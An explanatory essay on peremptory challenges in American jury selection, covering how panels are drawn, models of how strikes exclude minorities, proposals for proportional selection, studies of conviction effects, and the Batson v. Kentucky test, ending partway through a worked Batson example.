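# Peremptory Challenges and the Filtering of Randomly Drawn Panels

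## How a jury is drawn, questioned and cut down

A peremptory challenge, or strike, is a party's removal of a prospective juror without giving a reason. American courts draw prospective jurors at random, and a judge then excuses those who cannot serve or cannot be fair. In every state but Arizona, the lawyers for each side may then strike a limited number of those who remain. Because the lawyers choose whom to strike, the jurors who are sworn in are only partly a random sample.

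State courts mailed about 37.3 million jury summonses and held about 125,000 jury trials in 2019, according to estimates by Hannaford-Agor and Moffett (2023) in *Volume and Frequency of Jury Trials in State Courts*, a report for the National Center for State Courts, which does research for the state judiciary. At an average of 10.2 jurors a trial, fewer than 1.3 million people were sworn in, or about one for every 29 summonses. Halper and Kashner (2024), in *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race*, put the number who were qualified and available at more than 16 million. That figure is rough because it seems to be 44 percent of all the summonses, and 44 percent is the share qualified and available only in courts that mail the summons and the eligibility questionnaire together (about 70 percent of courts).

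### From a list to a panel

Kostyshak and Sukhatme (2025), in *Down to the Last Strike*, studied jury selection in one large Florida county and describe a procedure they consider typical of many states. The names come from a list of people who hold a driver's licence or a state identification card, so a Floridian with neither will never get a summons. Washington State uses a broader list, which merges registered voters with licensed drivers and card holders, according to the Washington State Legislature. Florida jurors must also be citizens, at least 18, residents of the county and free of felony convictions. Lawmakers set these rules long before any particular case, so chance does not decide who is eligible.

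A jury administrator draws names at random from a list and mails the summonses, but the people who turn up are no longer a random sample of that list. Hannaford-Agor and Moffett (2023), in *Performance Measures for Jury Operations*, found that in courts that use a single mailing, the post office returned 12 percent of summonses as undeliverable in 2019, and 14 percent of recipients never answered or never came. Courts disqualified 11 percent, exempted 10 percent (for advanced age or recent jury service, for example), excused 9 percent for reasons such as poor health or financial hardship, and deferred 7 percent to another date. These figures are averages of what courts reported, and with the 44 percent who were available, they add up to slightly more than 100 percent. Legislatures set the grounds for disqualification and exemption, courts decide requests to be excused, and people who ignore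 the summons in effect remove themselves.

Boone County, Missouri, summoned 24,000 people for jury service in 2023, according to Missouri Courts. The summonses sent to 4,197 people came back undelivered, and another 4,237 people did not respond. The court disqualified 1,552 people and excused 1,668. It assigned 9,925 to a week of service but asked only 3,097 of them to report, and 510 served on a jury.

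On the morning of the burglary trial, the administrator randomly picks some of the people who have reported for jury duty, gives each a random number and sends them to the courtroom. This group is called the panel, or venire. The numbering matters as much as the draw, because the jury will consist of the first people in line whom nobody removes. Nationally, nearly a quarter of those who report never reach a courtroom, in some cases because the defendant has pleaded guilty that day or the parties have settled.

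### The questioning

The judge then begins voir dire, the questioning of the panel before the jury is final. In the Florida county, the judge asks each juror a standard set of questions about fairness, and the lawyers follow up. Both sides are present throughout.

Courts differ widely in who questions the jurors. Under Rule 24 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a federal judge may question the jurors alone or let the lawyers do it. *Voir Dire Practices in U.S. Courts* (Hannaford-Agor and Moffett, 2023) draws on 5,681 reports of recent jury trials from judges and lawyers. Lawyers did all or most of the questioning in 49 percent of the state trials but only 17 percent of the federal ones. Earlier research suggests that jurors answer lawyers more candidly and are more likely to give a judge the answer that sounds respectable, but lawyers take longer.

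The median voir dire lasts two hours for the whole panel. In most trials the lawyers first see the list of names on the day of voir dire. In about a third of trials they get it at least two days ahead, which gives them time to look through court records and social media.

### One doubtful juror

Suppose a woman on the burglary panel says that thieves broke into her flat last year, and that she is not sure she could look at the defendant without thinking of it. The judge asks whether she could put that aside and decide on the evidence. She hesitates, then says, "I can be fair."

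The defence lawyer can make a challenge for cause, a request for the judge to remove a juror for a stated reason, usually bias. There is no limit on how many of these a party may make. The National Association of Attorneys General, in a 2020 article on the debate over strikes, separates two kinds of bias that justify removal. Implied bias follows from a relationship with a party, a witness or a lawyer, and the law presumes it whatever the juror says. Actual bias is a state of mind, and the judge has to decide whether the juror can try the case impartially. The woman has no tie to anyone involved, so the only question is whether she has actual bias. Her last answer is evidence that she can be impartial, though some judges would give more weight to her hesitation. A judge who believes her will refuse the challenge, and that ruling is final unless it is an abuse of discretion.

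If a lawyer does not believe a prospective juror's answers, he needs a peremptory strike to remove her. He does not have to show that she is biased, and he normally does not have to give a reason, but the Supreme Court has forbidden strikes based on race or sex, and the other side may object on that ground. Using the strike leaves him with one fewer for the rest of the panel.

A strike can also repair a judge's mistake. In the murder trial that led to *Ross v. Oklahoma* (1988), a prospective juror named Huling said he would automatically vote for death if the jury convicted. The judge wrongly refused to remove him for cause, so the defence used one of its nine strikes on him. The jury convicted Ross and sentenced him to death, and he argued on appeal that the error had deprived him of his full set of strikes. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four. The majority reasoned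 that Huling never sat on the jury and that Oklahoma had long required defendants to use their strikes to cure such errors.

More panel members are removed for cause than by peremptory challenge. In Florida data on trials from 2015 to 2017, judges removed 30.8 percent of panel members on their own initiative, a figure that appears to include hardship. The prosecution's challenges for cause removed another 2.7 percent and the defence's 2.3 percent. Prosecutors then used peremptory challenges to strike 9.6 percent, and defence lawyers struck 11.8 percent. Together, these peremptory strikes removed slightly more people than the 20.0 percent who served on a jury.

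### Two methods of striking, and how many strikes

Under the struck-jury method, the parties question the whole panel before using any strikes. The Florida county essentially works this way, and Kostyshak and Sukhatme give an example with a jury of six, the size Florida uses for everything except capital cases (all but three states seat twelve for a felony). In the example, each side has six strikes, and challenges for cause have already removed ten people. The lawyers go down the numbered line. The defence strikes jurors 4 and 5, the prosecution strikes juror 9, and they continue until the defence has used all six strikes and the prosecution four. Jurors 3, 6, 10, 12, 21 and 25 form the jury.

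Without any strikes, the jury would have been numbers 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. Half of the actual jurors were seated only because others were struck. The order of the line was still random, but a lawyer who strikes number 9 has already heard number 10 answer questions and knows what kind of juror he is getting.

Under the strike-and-replace method, by contrast, the parties must strike or accept jurors without knowing who comes next. The clerk fills the jury box, the lawyers question the people in it and strike some, and others from the panel take the empty chairs and are questioned too. A lawyer with doubts about the burgled woman has to weigh her against an unknown replacement. If he uses his last strike on her and the replacement is worse, he has no strike left to remove that person.

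Local rules on the order of strikes can add to the difficulty. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, *Rule 24.3 Jury Selection* gives the government one strike and the defence two in each of five rounds, then gives the government one more at the end. A side that passes may still strike someone already "in the box" later, but the pass uses up one of its strikes.

The number of strikes depends on the court and the charge. The federal figures below come from OpenJurist's *18 USC Appendix Rule 24*, which reprints the federal rule. The median comes from Halper and Kashner, and the two extremes come from Hannaford-Agor and Moffett.

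| Court and type of case | Prosecution | Defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal, government seeks death | 20 | 20 |
| Federal, other felony | 6 | 10 |
| Federal, misdemeanour | 3 | 3 |
| Median state, non-capital felony | 6 | 6 |
| Florida, most felonies | 6 | 6 |
| Florida, felony with a possible life sentence | 10 | 10 |
| New Jersey, non-capital felony | 20 | 20 |
| Arizona, non-capital felony | 0 | 0 |

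These allotments largely determine how many people a court has to bring in. Judge Brady of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana generally calls 35 to 40 people for a criminal trial with twelve jurors and two alternates. The two sides have 18 strikes in total, including one extra each for the alternates. If both sides use every strike, 32 people must remain after the challenges for cause, so three to eight can be excused for cause.

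### Where strikes came from

At common law a defendant on trial for a felony could strike 35 jurors, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Swain v. Alabama* (1965). The prosecutor originally had no limit, until an ordinance of 1305 required the Crown to give a cause for each removal. But William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that the king's lawyers did not have to state their cause until they had gone through the whole panel, and then only if they could not fill the jury without the people they had challenged. With a large enough panel, the Crown might never have to give a cause. Justices Antonin Scalia and John Paul Stevens still disagreed about whether that amounts to a right to strike when they argued over the same passage of Blackstone in *Holland v. Illinois* (1990), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the makeup of juries.

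The first US Congress acknowledged peremptory strikes in 1790, allowing up to 35 for a defendant charged with treason and 20 in other capital cases but none for the government, according to *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* by McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues. Scalia thought Congress took the prosecution's common-law right to strikes for granted. By the end of the Civil War, every state had granted prosecutors a limited number of strikes by statute. McMurdie and colleagues write that the prosecution's power fully emerged after the war, when emancipated Black Americans could in theory serve on juries, and that unscrupulous prosecutors used it to keep them off. McMurdie is one of the two Arizona judges who petitioned their state's supreme court to end strikes, so he is not a neutral historian here.

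Strikes are old, but they are not a constitutional right. In *Ross*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that they are created by statute and that each state may decide how many to allow, for what purpose and how they are used. It repeated in *United States v. Martinez-Salazar* (2000) that the Constitution does not require them. The Sixth Amendment guarantees an impartial jury, and strikes are one means of getting it, so Arizona could abolish them in 2022 without violating the federal Constitution.

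### What strikes are supposed to do

The usual defence of strikes is that each side removes the people it thinks most partial to the other, so those who remain should be nearer the middle. The majority in *Holland* relied on this idea when it described strikes as a way of eliminating "extremes of partiality on both sides".

Supporters also point to bias that a juror will not admit or does not notice. The burgled woman may be sincere and still wrong about herself, and a judge who has only her word can do little about it. Huling is a weaker example than he seems because he stated his bias openly, and the strike only corrected the judge's error, though the defence was still better off for having it.

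An accused person who has been able to remove the jurors he most feared may also find it easier to trust the rest and accept their verdict, and supporters think the public will too. The survey evidence on this is limited. Hannaford-Agor and Moffett found that judges and lawyers rated the seated jurors as less impartial in trials where the lawyers had used all their strikes. This is weak evidence against strikes, because lawyers would be expected to use them all when they dislike the panel.

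In *Holland*, by the defendant's account, the panel had 30 people, two of them Black, and the prosecutor struck both. Five justices held that the Sixth Amendment requires a panel drawn from a fair cross-section of the community but does not require the jury itself to be representative. Scalia wrote that the state may not skew the panel, but that once it is fairly drawn each side may use its strikes. McMurdie and colleagues object that there is little point in insisting on a representative panel if the parties may then work towards an unrepresentative jury. They also think it wasteful to summon extra people only so that lawyers can send them home.

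The two camps disagree about what makes a jury impartial. One holds that impartiality comes from removing people with extreme views, so the jury need not preserve the panel's makeup. The other holds that it comes from bringing different kinds of people together, so any strike may be a loss. The first view also depends on lawyers being able to tell who is extreme, and after a short voir dire they often have little to go on. In *Swain*, the Court acknowledged that lawyers strike on grounds such as race, religion, nationality and occupation. It said they ask whether someone from a different group is less likely to be partial, without determining whether this juror is. Strikes based on such guesses affect large and small groups unequally. The prosecutor in *Holland* needed two strikes to remove every Black member of the panel, while even New Jersey's twenty strikes would not have been enough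 to remove the other 28 members.

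## What strikes do to a random draw

Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of the population and a court draws a jury of twelve at random. On average, 2.4 of the jurors will belong to the group. Each juror has a 0.8 chance of coming from outside it, so about 7 percent of juries (0.8 to the twelfth power) will include no one from the group.

If each side has six strikes, the court draws a panel of 24 so that twelve people remain after all the strikes are used. If one side uses all six on members of the group and the other strikes only people outside it, a member can reach the jury only if the panel includes at least seven of them. The average panel has 4.8, and 81 percent of panels have six or fewer. So the chance of a jury with no members rises from 7 percent to 81 percent, and the average number of members falls from 2.4 to about 0.3.

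The other side's strikes remove six people from outside the group, but this doesn't help the group much because in most trials no member is left to take the open seats. The same calculation for groups of other sizes shows that the result depends heavily on the group's share of the population.

| Group's share of the population | No members, random draw | No members, after strikes | Average members, random draw | Average members, after strikes |
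| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 28% | 99% | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 7% | 81% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 1% | 39% | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.02% | 1% | 6.0 | 6.0 |

When the two groups are equal in size, the two sides' strikes cancel out on average. When only one person in ten belongs to a group, six strikes are nearly always enough to remove every member, and the other side's six strikes do not change this.

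These figures are a worst case, because few lawyers would use every strike on one group. According to Kostyshak and Sukhatme, a 2009 study of 277 civil trials by Diamond and colleagues found that the two sides' strikes followed race and ethnicity but tended to cancel each other out. The law forbids strikes based on race, but the same arithmetic applies to any group a lawyer can pick out, such as nurses or people who distrust the police.

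### A model of how each side strikes

In theory, a lawyer cares about group membership only as a clue to how someone will vote. Steven Brams and Morton Davis built a model of jury selection on that idea in 1978, and *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (Moro and Van der Linden, 2022) extended that model to a population with two groups.

In the model, every prospective juror has a conviction probability, which is the chance that he will vote to convict. Both sides learn this probability during voir dire and agree on it. Since a conviction normally needs a unanimous jury, they take the chance of conviction to be the product of all the jurors' probabilities. The prosecution tries to maximize that product and the defence tries to minimize it. Multiplying the probabilities treats the jurors' votes as independent, so the model leaves out the effects of deliberation.

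The probabilities stand for what the lawyers believe. If both lawyers wrongly think that members of some group lean towards acquittal, the prosecution will still strike them.

Under the struck-jury method, the parties question everyone before striking. The prosecution does best by striking the people least likely to vote to convict, and the defence by striking those most likely to. With six strikes each and a panel of 24, the middle twelve become the jury.

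Strike-and-replace is harder to play well, because a side that strikes someone doesn't know who the replacement will be. In the version Moro and Van der Linden study, prospective jurors come forward one at a time. Each side sets a threshold and strikes a person only if that person is worse for it than the result it can expect by continuing. The threshold moves as seats fill and strikes run out. Brams and Davis showed that the prosecution's threshold always lies below the defence's, so the two sides never want to strike the same person.

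Moro and Van der Linden give an example with a single juror and one strike for each side. A minority makes up 10 percent of the population. Its members' conviction probabilities lie between 0 and 0.5, and those of the majority lie between 0.5 and 1. A random draw would seat a minority juror 10 percent of the time.

Under the struck-jury method, the court brings in three people, each side strikes one, and the person with the middle conviction probability serves. If only one of the three belongs to the minority, that person has the lowest conviction probability and the prosecution strikes him. A minority juror therefore serves only when at least two of the three belong to the minority, which has a 2.8 percent chance of happening.

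Under strike-and-replace, the prosecution will strike any first juror with a conviction probability below about 0.62, the probability it can expect after using its strike while the defence still has one. Suppose the first person belongs to the majority and has a probability of 0.55. The prosecution strikes him. If the next person comes from the minority, the defence accepts and the prosecution has no strike left. Had it seen all three people at the start, the prosecution would have kept its strike for the minority juror. Sequences like this one, and a few in which both sides run out of strikes, raise the minority's chance to 6.6 percent.

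That is still well short of 10 percent, and the tradeoff is that strike-and-replace seats someone from the most acquittal-prone 5 percent of the population in 3.3 percent of cases, more than twice as often as the struck-jury method.

### Fewer extremes or more minority jurors

With twelve jurors and six strikes a side, the struck-jury method excludes extreme jurors far more reliably than strike-and-replace. Moro and Van der Linden simulated 50,000 jury selections for each set of assumptions and counted the juries with at least one person from the most acquittal-prone tenth of the population. More than 70 percent of randomly drawn juries included such a person, compared with 27 to 29 percent under strike-and-replace and less than 1 percent under the struck-jury method.

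The last figure restates the 10 percent row of the table above, because the most acquittal-prone tenth of jurors is also a 10 percent group. The prosecution can strike all of these jurors unless the panel includes seven or more of them. When most members of a minority are at one end of the range, strikes against extreme jurors also remove the minority.

How much representation a minority loses to strikes depends on how far apart the lawyers think the groups' views are. In the simulations with views far apart, the average conviction probability was one in six in one group and five in six in the other. With views moderately apart, the averages were one in three and two in three, and with views slightly apart, the two groups overlapped heavily. The table gives the share of juries with at least one minority juror.

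| Groups' views | Minority of 10%: strike-and-replace | Minority of 10%: struck jury | Minority of 25%: strike-and-replace | Minority of 25%: struck jury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far apart | 17% | 2% | 57% | 45% |
| Moderately apart | 47% | 38% | 88% | 84% |
| Slightly apart | 67% | 64% | 96% | 95% |
| Random draw, for comparison | 72% | 72% | 97% | 97% |

Both methods exclude few minority jurors when the two groups vote in similar ways, so the choice between them hardly matters then, but both exclude many when the groups vote very differently. A lawyer who overestimates this difference will therefore exclude more minority jurors than he would if he knew the jurors' real views.

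American courts have disagreed for decades about which method is better. Moro and Van der Linden quote Bermant and Shapard, who argued in 1981 that the struck-jury method is always preferable because lawyers know more when they strike. They also cite a 1994 memorandum on judges' practices, which reported that some judges preferred lawyers not to know who would replace a struck juror, because that makes it harder for them to plan to remove a group. Both arguments have some merit under the model's assumptions.

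A court can also change the number of strikes. More strikes mean fewer extreme jurors and fewer minority jurors under either method, but the number of extreme jurors falls much faster under the struck-jury method. Moro and Van der Linden simulated a pool with a 20 percent minority and a moderate difference between the two groups' views. For every strike-and-replace allotment from two to eighteen a side, they found a smaller struck-jury allotment that left fewer extreme jurors and more minority jurors. This looks like the paper's most useful result for anyone writing court rules, although it does not hold for every distribution of views.

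Strike-and-replace can seat more extreme jurors than a random draw would. Moro and Van der Linden found this in a case with a jury of one, one strike for each side, and a population in which three-quarters of people would almost certainly acquit and the rest would almost certainly convict. The prosecution usually strikes the first person drawn, who is likely to acquit, and then only the defence has a strike left. Moro and Van der Linden call such cases unusual and found none in their simulations with symmetrical distributions.

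### Lopsided juries

Under the struck-jury method, removing people at both extremes can make unbalanced juries more likely. Francis Flanagan showed in 2015 that the method increases the chance, compared with a random draw, that all the jurors come from the same side of the median, the point with half the population below it and half above. Moro and Van der Linden extended the proof to juries in which a large majority comes from one side.

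Suppose a panel of 24 has fifteen people below the population median for willingness to convict and nine above it. The prosecution strikes the six lowest and the defence the six highest, leaving nine jurors below the median and three above. The acquittal-leaning share rises from 63 percent of the panel to 75 percent of the jury because the larger group loses the same number of people as the smaller one.

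Moro and Van der Linden's formula for the odds does not depend on how views are distributed. With six strikes a side, the chance that all twelve jurors come from below the median is 1.1 percent, compared with 0.02 percent for a random draw. The chance that at least nine jurors fall on the same side of the median is about 31 percent, compared with 15 percent for a random draw.

Strikes can therefore remove extreme jurors, but the jury as a whole may still be unbalanced. The effect of an imbalance depends largely on how views are distributed near the median. If most people hold moderate views, a jury with nine members just below the median will behave much like one with nine just above it. But if the population is divided into two hostile camps with few people in between, a nine-to-three split could decide the case.

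### Letting each side choose jurors as well as strike them

Since the 1980s, some legal scholars have proposed letting each side choose some of the jurors, which they call affirmative selection. *Selecting Proportional Juries* (Takatsuji 2026) shows why neither strikes nor affirmative selection is enough alone. The paper defines a method as proportional if a side that likes a given share of the panel can guarantee, whatever the other side does, that it likes at least that share of the jury, rounded down to a whole number of jurors.

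In his example, a jury of ten is selected from a panel of 70 blue and 30 red people. One side prefers blue jurors and the other prefers red, so a proportional method must let the first side secure seven blue jurors and the second secure three red ones. If each side gets 45 strikes, the side that prefers blue can strike all 30 red people, leaving the minority with no jurors. If each side instead chooses five jurors, the side that prefers red can fill half the jury with red jurors, which over-represents a group that makes up 30 percent of the panel.

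Takatsuji solves this by mixing choices and strikes in a fixed order, so that neither side gets too far ahead. In his example, once one side has chosen two jurors, the other must have had between 9 and 27 strikes. With 28, it could limit a group of 30 people to two jurors, although their share is three. With only 8, it could not stop its opponent from seating two jurors from a group of ten, whose share is one. He proves that a mixture is proportional if and only if it stays within bounds of this kind at every step.

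For the panel of 24 in the opening example, the number of people one side has chosen and the number the other side has struck may never differ by more than one. Six rounds satisfy this rule if, in each round, both sides strike one person and then both choose one. Each side still has six strikes. Suppose the panel includes five members of the group. The hostile side strikes one and the friendly side chooses one, then the same happens again, and the hostile side strikes the last. Two members serve, which is the group's proportional share of the 12 seats (2.5) rounded down.

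Under this method, the group has no juror only when fewer than two of its members are on the panel. For a group that makes up 20 percent of the population, that happens about 3 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a random draw and 81 percent when the sides have only strikes.

To use the guarantee, a side ranks the whole panel, then always chooses the best person still available and strikes the worst. This method also works for preferences with more than two levels. If a side likes blue best, then purple, then red, it can secure the right share of blue jurors and, at the same time, the right share of blue and purple jurors combined.

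However, the guarantee belongs to the litigants, not the group. If both sides would rather not have a certain kind of juror, neither will use a choice on one. The method also selects only from the existing panel, so it cannot help people whom the court never summoned or who never replied.

A side may also gain by hiding what it wants. Takatsuji considers a version in which both sides give the judge a ranking and the judge makes the strikes and choices for them. Suppose there are three people, A, B and C, for one seat. The first side prefers them in that order, and the second prefers B, then A, then C. The first side strikes, then the second strikes, and then the first chooses. If both rank honestly, the first side's strike removes C, the second side's removes A, and B serves. But if the first side pretends that B is its last choice, its strike removes B, the second side's removes C, and A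 serves.

With three or more litigants, there are also panels for which no mixture of strikes and choices gives every litigant a proportional jury. Takatsuji proves that with six or more, no method of any kind can do so in all cases. This could matter when several defendants with different interests stand trial together.

*Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rule for sharing a cake, in which one person cuts and the other chooses, to select a representative group. One party divides the population into as many groups as there are places to fill, and the other picks one person from each group.

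The earlier panel of 24, with four minority members, shows why this can work. One side divides the panel into twelve pairs, and the other picks one juror from each. If the dividing side wants minority jurors, it should pair the four with each other, so that its opponent has to pick two of them. If it spread them over four pairs, its opponent would pick none. A dividing side that wants to keep them out should also pair them with each other, because four separate pairs would let its opponent pick all four. Either way, two of the twelve jurors come from the minority, which is exactly its share of the panel. *Adversarial Sampling* (2026), the same authors' July presentation of this work, names citizens' assemblies and test cases in mass litigation as other places where parties with opposing interests need a fair sample.

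### Whether the draw changes the verdict

Strikes would matter little if any twelve people reached the same verdict on the same evidence. Researchers can test whether they do because panels are drawn at random. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, working paper 2010, journal version 2012) examined trials in Sarasota and Lake counties in Florida. Both counties were largely white, so randomly drawn panels often had no Black members.

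Juries drawn from all-white panels convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the panel included at least one Black person, the gap disappeared. If chance alone decides which defendants face an all-white panel, differences in the crimes or the evidence should not explain this pattern.

The gap disappeared even if the Black panel member never served on the jury. Kostyshak and Sukhatme, discussing the study, point out that strikes could explain this. A prosecutor who thinks that a Black juror will favour a Black defendant may strike that juror, which leaves him one fewer strike to use on others he distrusts. The resulting jury may be all white and still be kinder to the defendant than a jury from an all-white panel. Anwar and colleagues also found that comparing verdicts with the race of the seated jurors makes the effect look much smaller than it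 is.

Kostyshak and Sukhatme summarise other researchers' studies of age and sex, which used the same kind of lottery. Panels with older members convict more often. In Palm Beach and Hillsborough counties, defendants on drug charges were convicted less often when chance put more people of their own sex near the front of the line. A rise of about ten percentage points in the weighted share of such jurors lowered conviction rates by 18 points.

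All these studies depend on traits that appear in court records, but lawyers see much more, such as a juror's job, manner or reluctance to answer. Kostyshak and Sukhatme therefore use the lawyers' behaviour to measure the panel. A defence lawyer who used every strike probably disliked the panel more than one who stopped with one left. In 567 cases from their Florida county, 185 defendants used all their strikes and 125 stopped one short, and they compared the two groups' outcomes.

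Defendants who ran out of strikes were convicted on a larger share of their charges than those who did not, by about 12 percentage points. The difference was 18 to 20 points for Black defendants and 4 to 7 points for other defendants, the latter too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Kostyshak and Sukhatme attribute the overall result to Black defendants, but when they tested directly for a difference by race, they could not rule out that the effect was the same for everyone. Running out of strikes made no significant difference for prosecutors.

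These figures show the effect of a bad draw only if the two sets of cases are alike on average in everything except the jurors. They may not be, because the lawyer decides whether to use the last strike, even though the panel is drawn at random. A lawyer with a weak case might be more anxious about the jury and strike more people, and his client would be more likely to lose regardless of who was on the panel.

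Kostyshak and Sukhatme tested whether defendants with weak cases simply use more strikes. They read the sworn police statement in each case and recorded whether the prosecution had evidence such as a confession, forensic evidence or video. The two sets of cases looked similar, and the result was almost unchanged when they allowed for these differences. It was also almost unchanged when they allowed for the charge, the judge, and the lawyers' experience and law schools. They then compared defendants who stopped one strike short with those who stopped two short. If weak cases explained the result, the conviction rate should also be higher for those who stopped one short, but the difference was close to zero.

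The last check is the most convincing, because there is no obvious reason nervous lawyers would show up only at the limit, but it is not conclusive. Among lawyers who had used all their strikes in one case and stopped one short in another, the overall effect was smaller and the statistical evidence for it weaker, although the effect for Black defendants remained. The study also covers only one county.

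If the assumption holds, the effect of luck is probably larger than 12 points. Some defendants who used every strike did not want another, so their panels were not especially bad, and including them shrinks the measured difference. The study cannot show whether the extra convictions were mistakes, because nobody knows which defendants were guilty. But two similar defendants in the same courthouse seem to have faced quite different odds of conviction because they drew different panels.

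### Whether more strikes would leave less to luck

Kostyshak and Sukhatme suggest giving both sides more strikes. A defendant with an unfavourable panel could then remove more of the people he fears, making his jury more like a luckier defendant's. Defendants ran out of strikes in 31 percent of cases and prosecutors in only 17 percent, so an equal increase would probably help the defence more often. They also propose a way to test whether any court allows enough strikes. If it does, few parties should use them all, or those who do should fare no worse than those who have one left.

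This seems to conflict with Flanagan's result that strikes make lopsided juries more common. A rough calculation with the struck-jury method suggests that either effect can be the larger, depending on how views are distributed. Suppose first that jurors' conviction probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The jury's average then varies from one jury to the next with a standard deviation of 0.083 under a random draw, 0.081 with six strikes a side, and 0.072 with twelve. More strikes leave less to luck in this case, though six a side make almost no difference.

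Suppose the population is split into two equal and opposed camps, with nobody in between. The standard deviation of one camp's share of the jury is 0.14 under a random draw, 0.20 with six strikes a side and 0.24 with twelve. Here each extra strike makes the verdict depend more on which camp happened to be larger on the panel.

Real opinion about crime and the police presumably lies between these two cases, and it may be closer to the second in a trial that divides people by race. Extra strikes would also make it easier to remove a small minority entirely, so prospective jurors from that minority are the most likely to be harmed by making juries more predictable. The proposal also assumes that lawyers can tell which jurors will hurt their case, which is disputed. Arizona's abolition of strikes gives researchers a more direct way to see how strikes affect conviction rates.

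## Batson v. Kentucky and its three-step test

A few strikes can remove a small minority from a jury, and the main legal check on this is the rule in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986). James Batson, a Black man, went on trial in Louisville for second-degree burglary and receiving stolen goods. After the judge questioned the panel and excused some people for cause, the prosecutor had six strikes and the defence nine, and both sides crossed names off a list at the same time. The prosecutor struck all four Black people on the panel, leaving an all-white jury.

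Batson's lawyer asked the judge to discharge the jury. The judge refused without asking the prosecutor for a reason, saying that the parties were entitled to "strike anybody they want to." The jury convicted Batson on both counts. The Supreme Court of Kentucky rejected his complaint about the jury in a single paragraph, following an earlier decision that the strikes in one trial were not enough to prove discrimination.

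### The burden under Swain

That decision was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Swain v. Alabama* (1965). Robert Swain, a Black man, had been sentenced to death for rape in Talladega County, Alabama. Black men made up 26 percent of the county's men over 21 (only men could serve on juries). The average criminal panel included six or seven Black men, yet no Black man had served on a trial jury since about 1950.

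In the county where Swain was tried, about 75 people usually remained on the panel in a capital case after excuses and challenges for cause. The defence then struck two people for every one the prosecution struck until twelve were left, so the prosecutor had about 21 strikes. Swain's panel had eight Black men. Two were exempt and the prosecutor struck the other six, which would have taken less than a third of his strikes.

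The Court upheld the conviction. It presumed that a prosecutor uses his strikes to get a fair jury, and held that a defendant could not overcome this presumption by showing that the prosecutor had struck every Black person on the panel, or by alleging that he had struck them because they were Black. A defendant might win by proving that the prosecutor removed Black jurors in case after case, whatever the crime and whoever the defendant, so that none ever served. Swain's evidence seems close to that, but the Court found that he had not shown that prosecutors were responsible for what happened in the earlier trials, since defence lawyers had strikes too.

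Later defendants therefore had to reconstruct many old trials, including the race of the defendants, the panels and the jurors, and how each side had used its strikes. Some courts did not record jurors' race or transcribe voir dire, which made the proof impossible. Few defendants compiled such figures, but Justice Thurgood Marshall collected some in his *Batson* opinion. In 100 felony trials in Dallas County, Texas, in 1983 and 1984, prosecutors struck 405 of 467 eligible Black jurors.

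### The decision and the objections to it

The U.S. Supreme Court overruled this part of *Swain* by seven votes to two. It held that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection forbids prosecutors to strike people because of their race, or on the assumption that Black jurors cannot be fair to the prosecution when the defendant is Black. A defendant could now base an objection on the strikes in his own trial alone. The majority saw no sense in making several defendants suffer discrimination before one could object. It also said that such discrimination harms the struck juror and the wider public.

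Batson's lawyer had argued that the Sixth Amendment entitled his client to a jury drawn from a cross section of the community, apparently so that the justices would not have to reconsider *Swain*. The Court ruled on equal protection grounds instead, and four years later it rejected the Sixth Amendment argument in *Holland v. Illinois*. In *Batson* itself, the Court sent the case back for the trial judge to examine the Louisville prosecutor's reasons, without finding that he had discriminated.

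Marshall joined the majority but predicted that racial strikes would continue unless peremptory challenges were abolished. He would have banned them for prosecutors and allowed states to ban them for defendants too. The majority replied that it had no reason to think prosecutors would ignore their duty, and that it could assume trial judges would be alert to discrimination. It cited the experience of states with a similar rule to show that the procedure was workable, but offered no evidence that the rule had reduced discrimination there.

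Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting, defended strikes as a way to act on beliefs that people would rather not state in court. He quoted the legal scholar Barbara Babcock, who had argued that some generalisations about groups are right more often than not, and that making lawyers state them openly would be divisive. In his own example, an Asian defendant is on trial for his life for killing a white person. The white panel members all deny any prejudice, and the defendant doesn't believe them but cannot say why. Burger expected the new rule to apply to the defence too, which would require such a defendant to justify his hunch. He saw no middle ground between challenges that need a reason and those that don't, and thought that once judges began to inspect reasons, strikes would turn into challenges for cause.

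He also warned that lawyers would have to ask jurors their race for the record. A court in California had reversed a conviction because it assumed that no Black juror had served, and a woman from the jury then called the press to say that she was Black.

Justice William Rehnquist argued instead that striking Black jurors from the trials of Black defendants was not unequal if prosecutors also struck white jurors from the trials of white defendants, and so on for every group. He admitted that such strikes rest on crude stereotypes that may often be wrong. But a few strikes can clear a jury of a small minority but not of the white majority. Rehnquist dismissed this objection in a footnote that refers readers to a lower court's opinion criticizing it.

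### One strike taken through the test

Suppose a Black man is on trial for robbery and the panel includes three Black people. The prosecutor has already struck one of them and now strikes another, a bus driver who answered every question politely and briefly. The defence lawyer makes a Batson objection.

The defence must first make a prima facie case, which means pointing to facts that suggest the prosecutor struck the driver because of race. The defence lawyer says that two of the prosecutor's three strikes removed Black people, and that the prosecutor asked the driver only one question but asked most of the white jurors several. If the judge thought this was too little, the objection would fail and the prosecutor would not have to explain the strike. Here the judge thinks it is enough.

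The prosecutor must now give a neutral reason. *Batson* required the reason to be clear, reasonably specific and related to the case, though it need not be strong enough to support a challenge for cause. He cannot say that he expected the driver to side with a Black defendant, and he cannot simply assert his good faith. He says that the driver kept looking at his watch and that he wants jurors who will pay attention. That is enough at this stage, because he only has to produce a reason, not prove it.

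At the third step, the judge decides whether the defence has shown that the prosecutor's real purpose was more likely than not discriminatory. The defence lawyer points out that the prosecutor left a white accountant on the jury even though she also kept checking her watch. This comparison is called comparative juror analysis. If the reason did not apply equally to the accountant, the prosecutor should be able to say why. The prosecutor answers that she seemed more engaged when she spoke.

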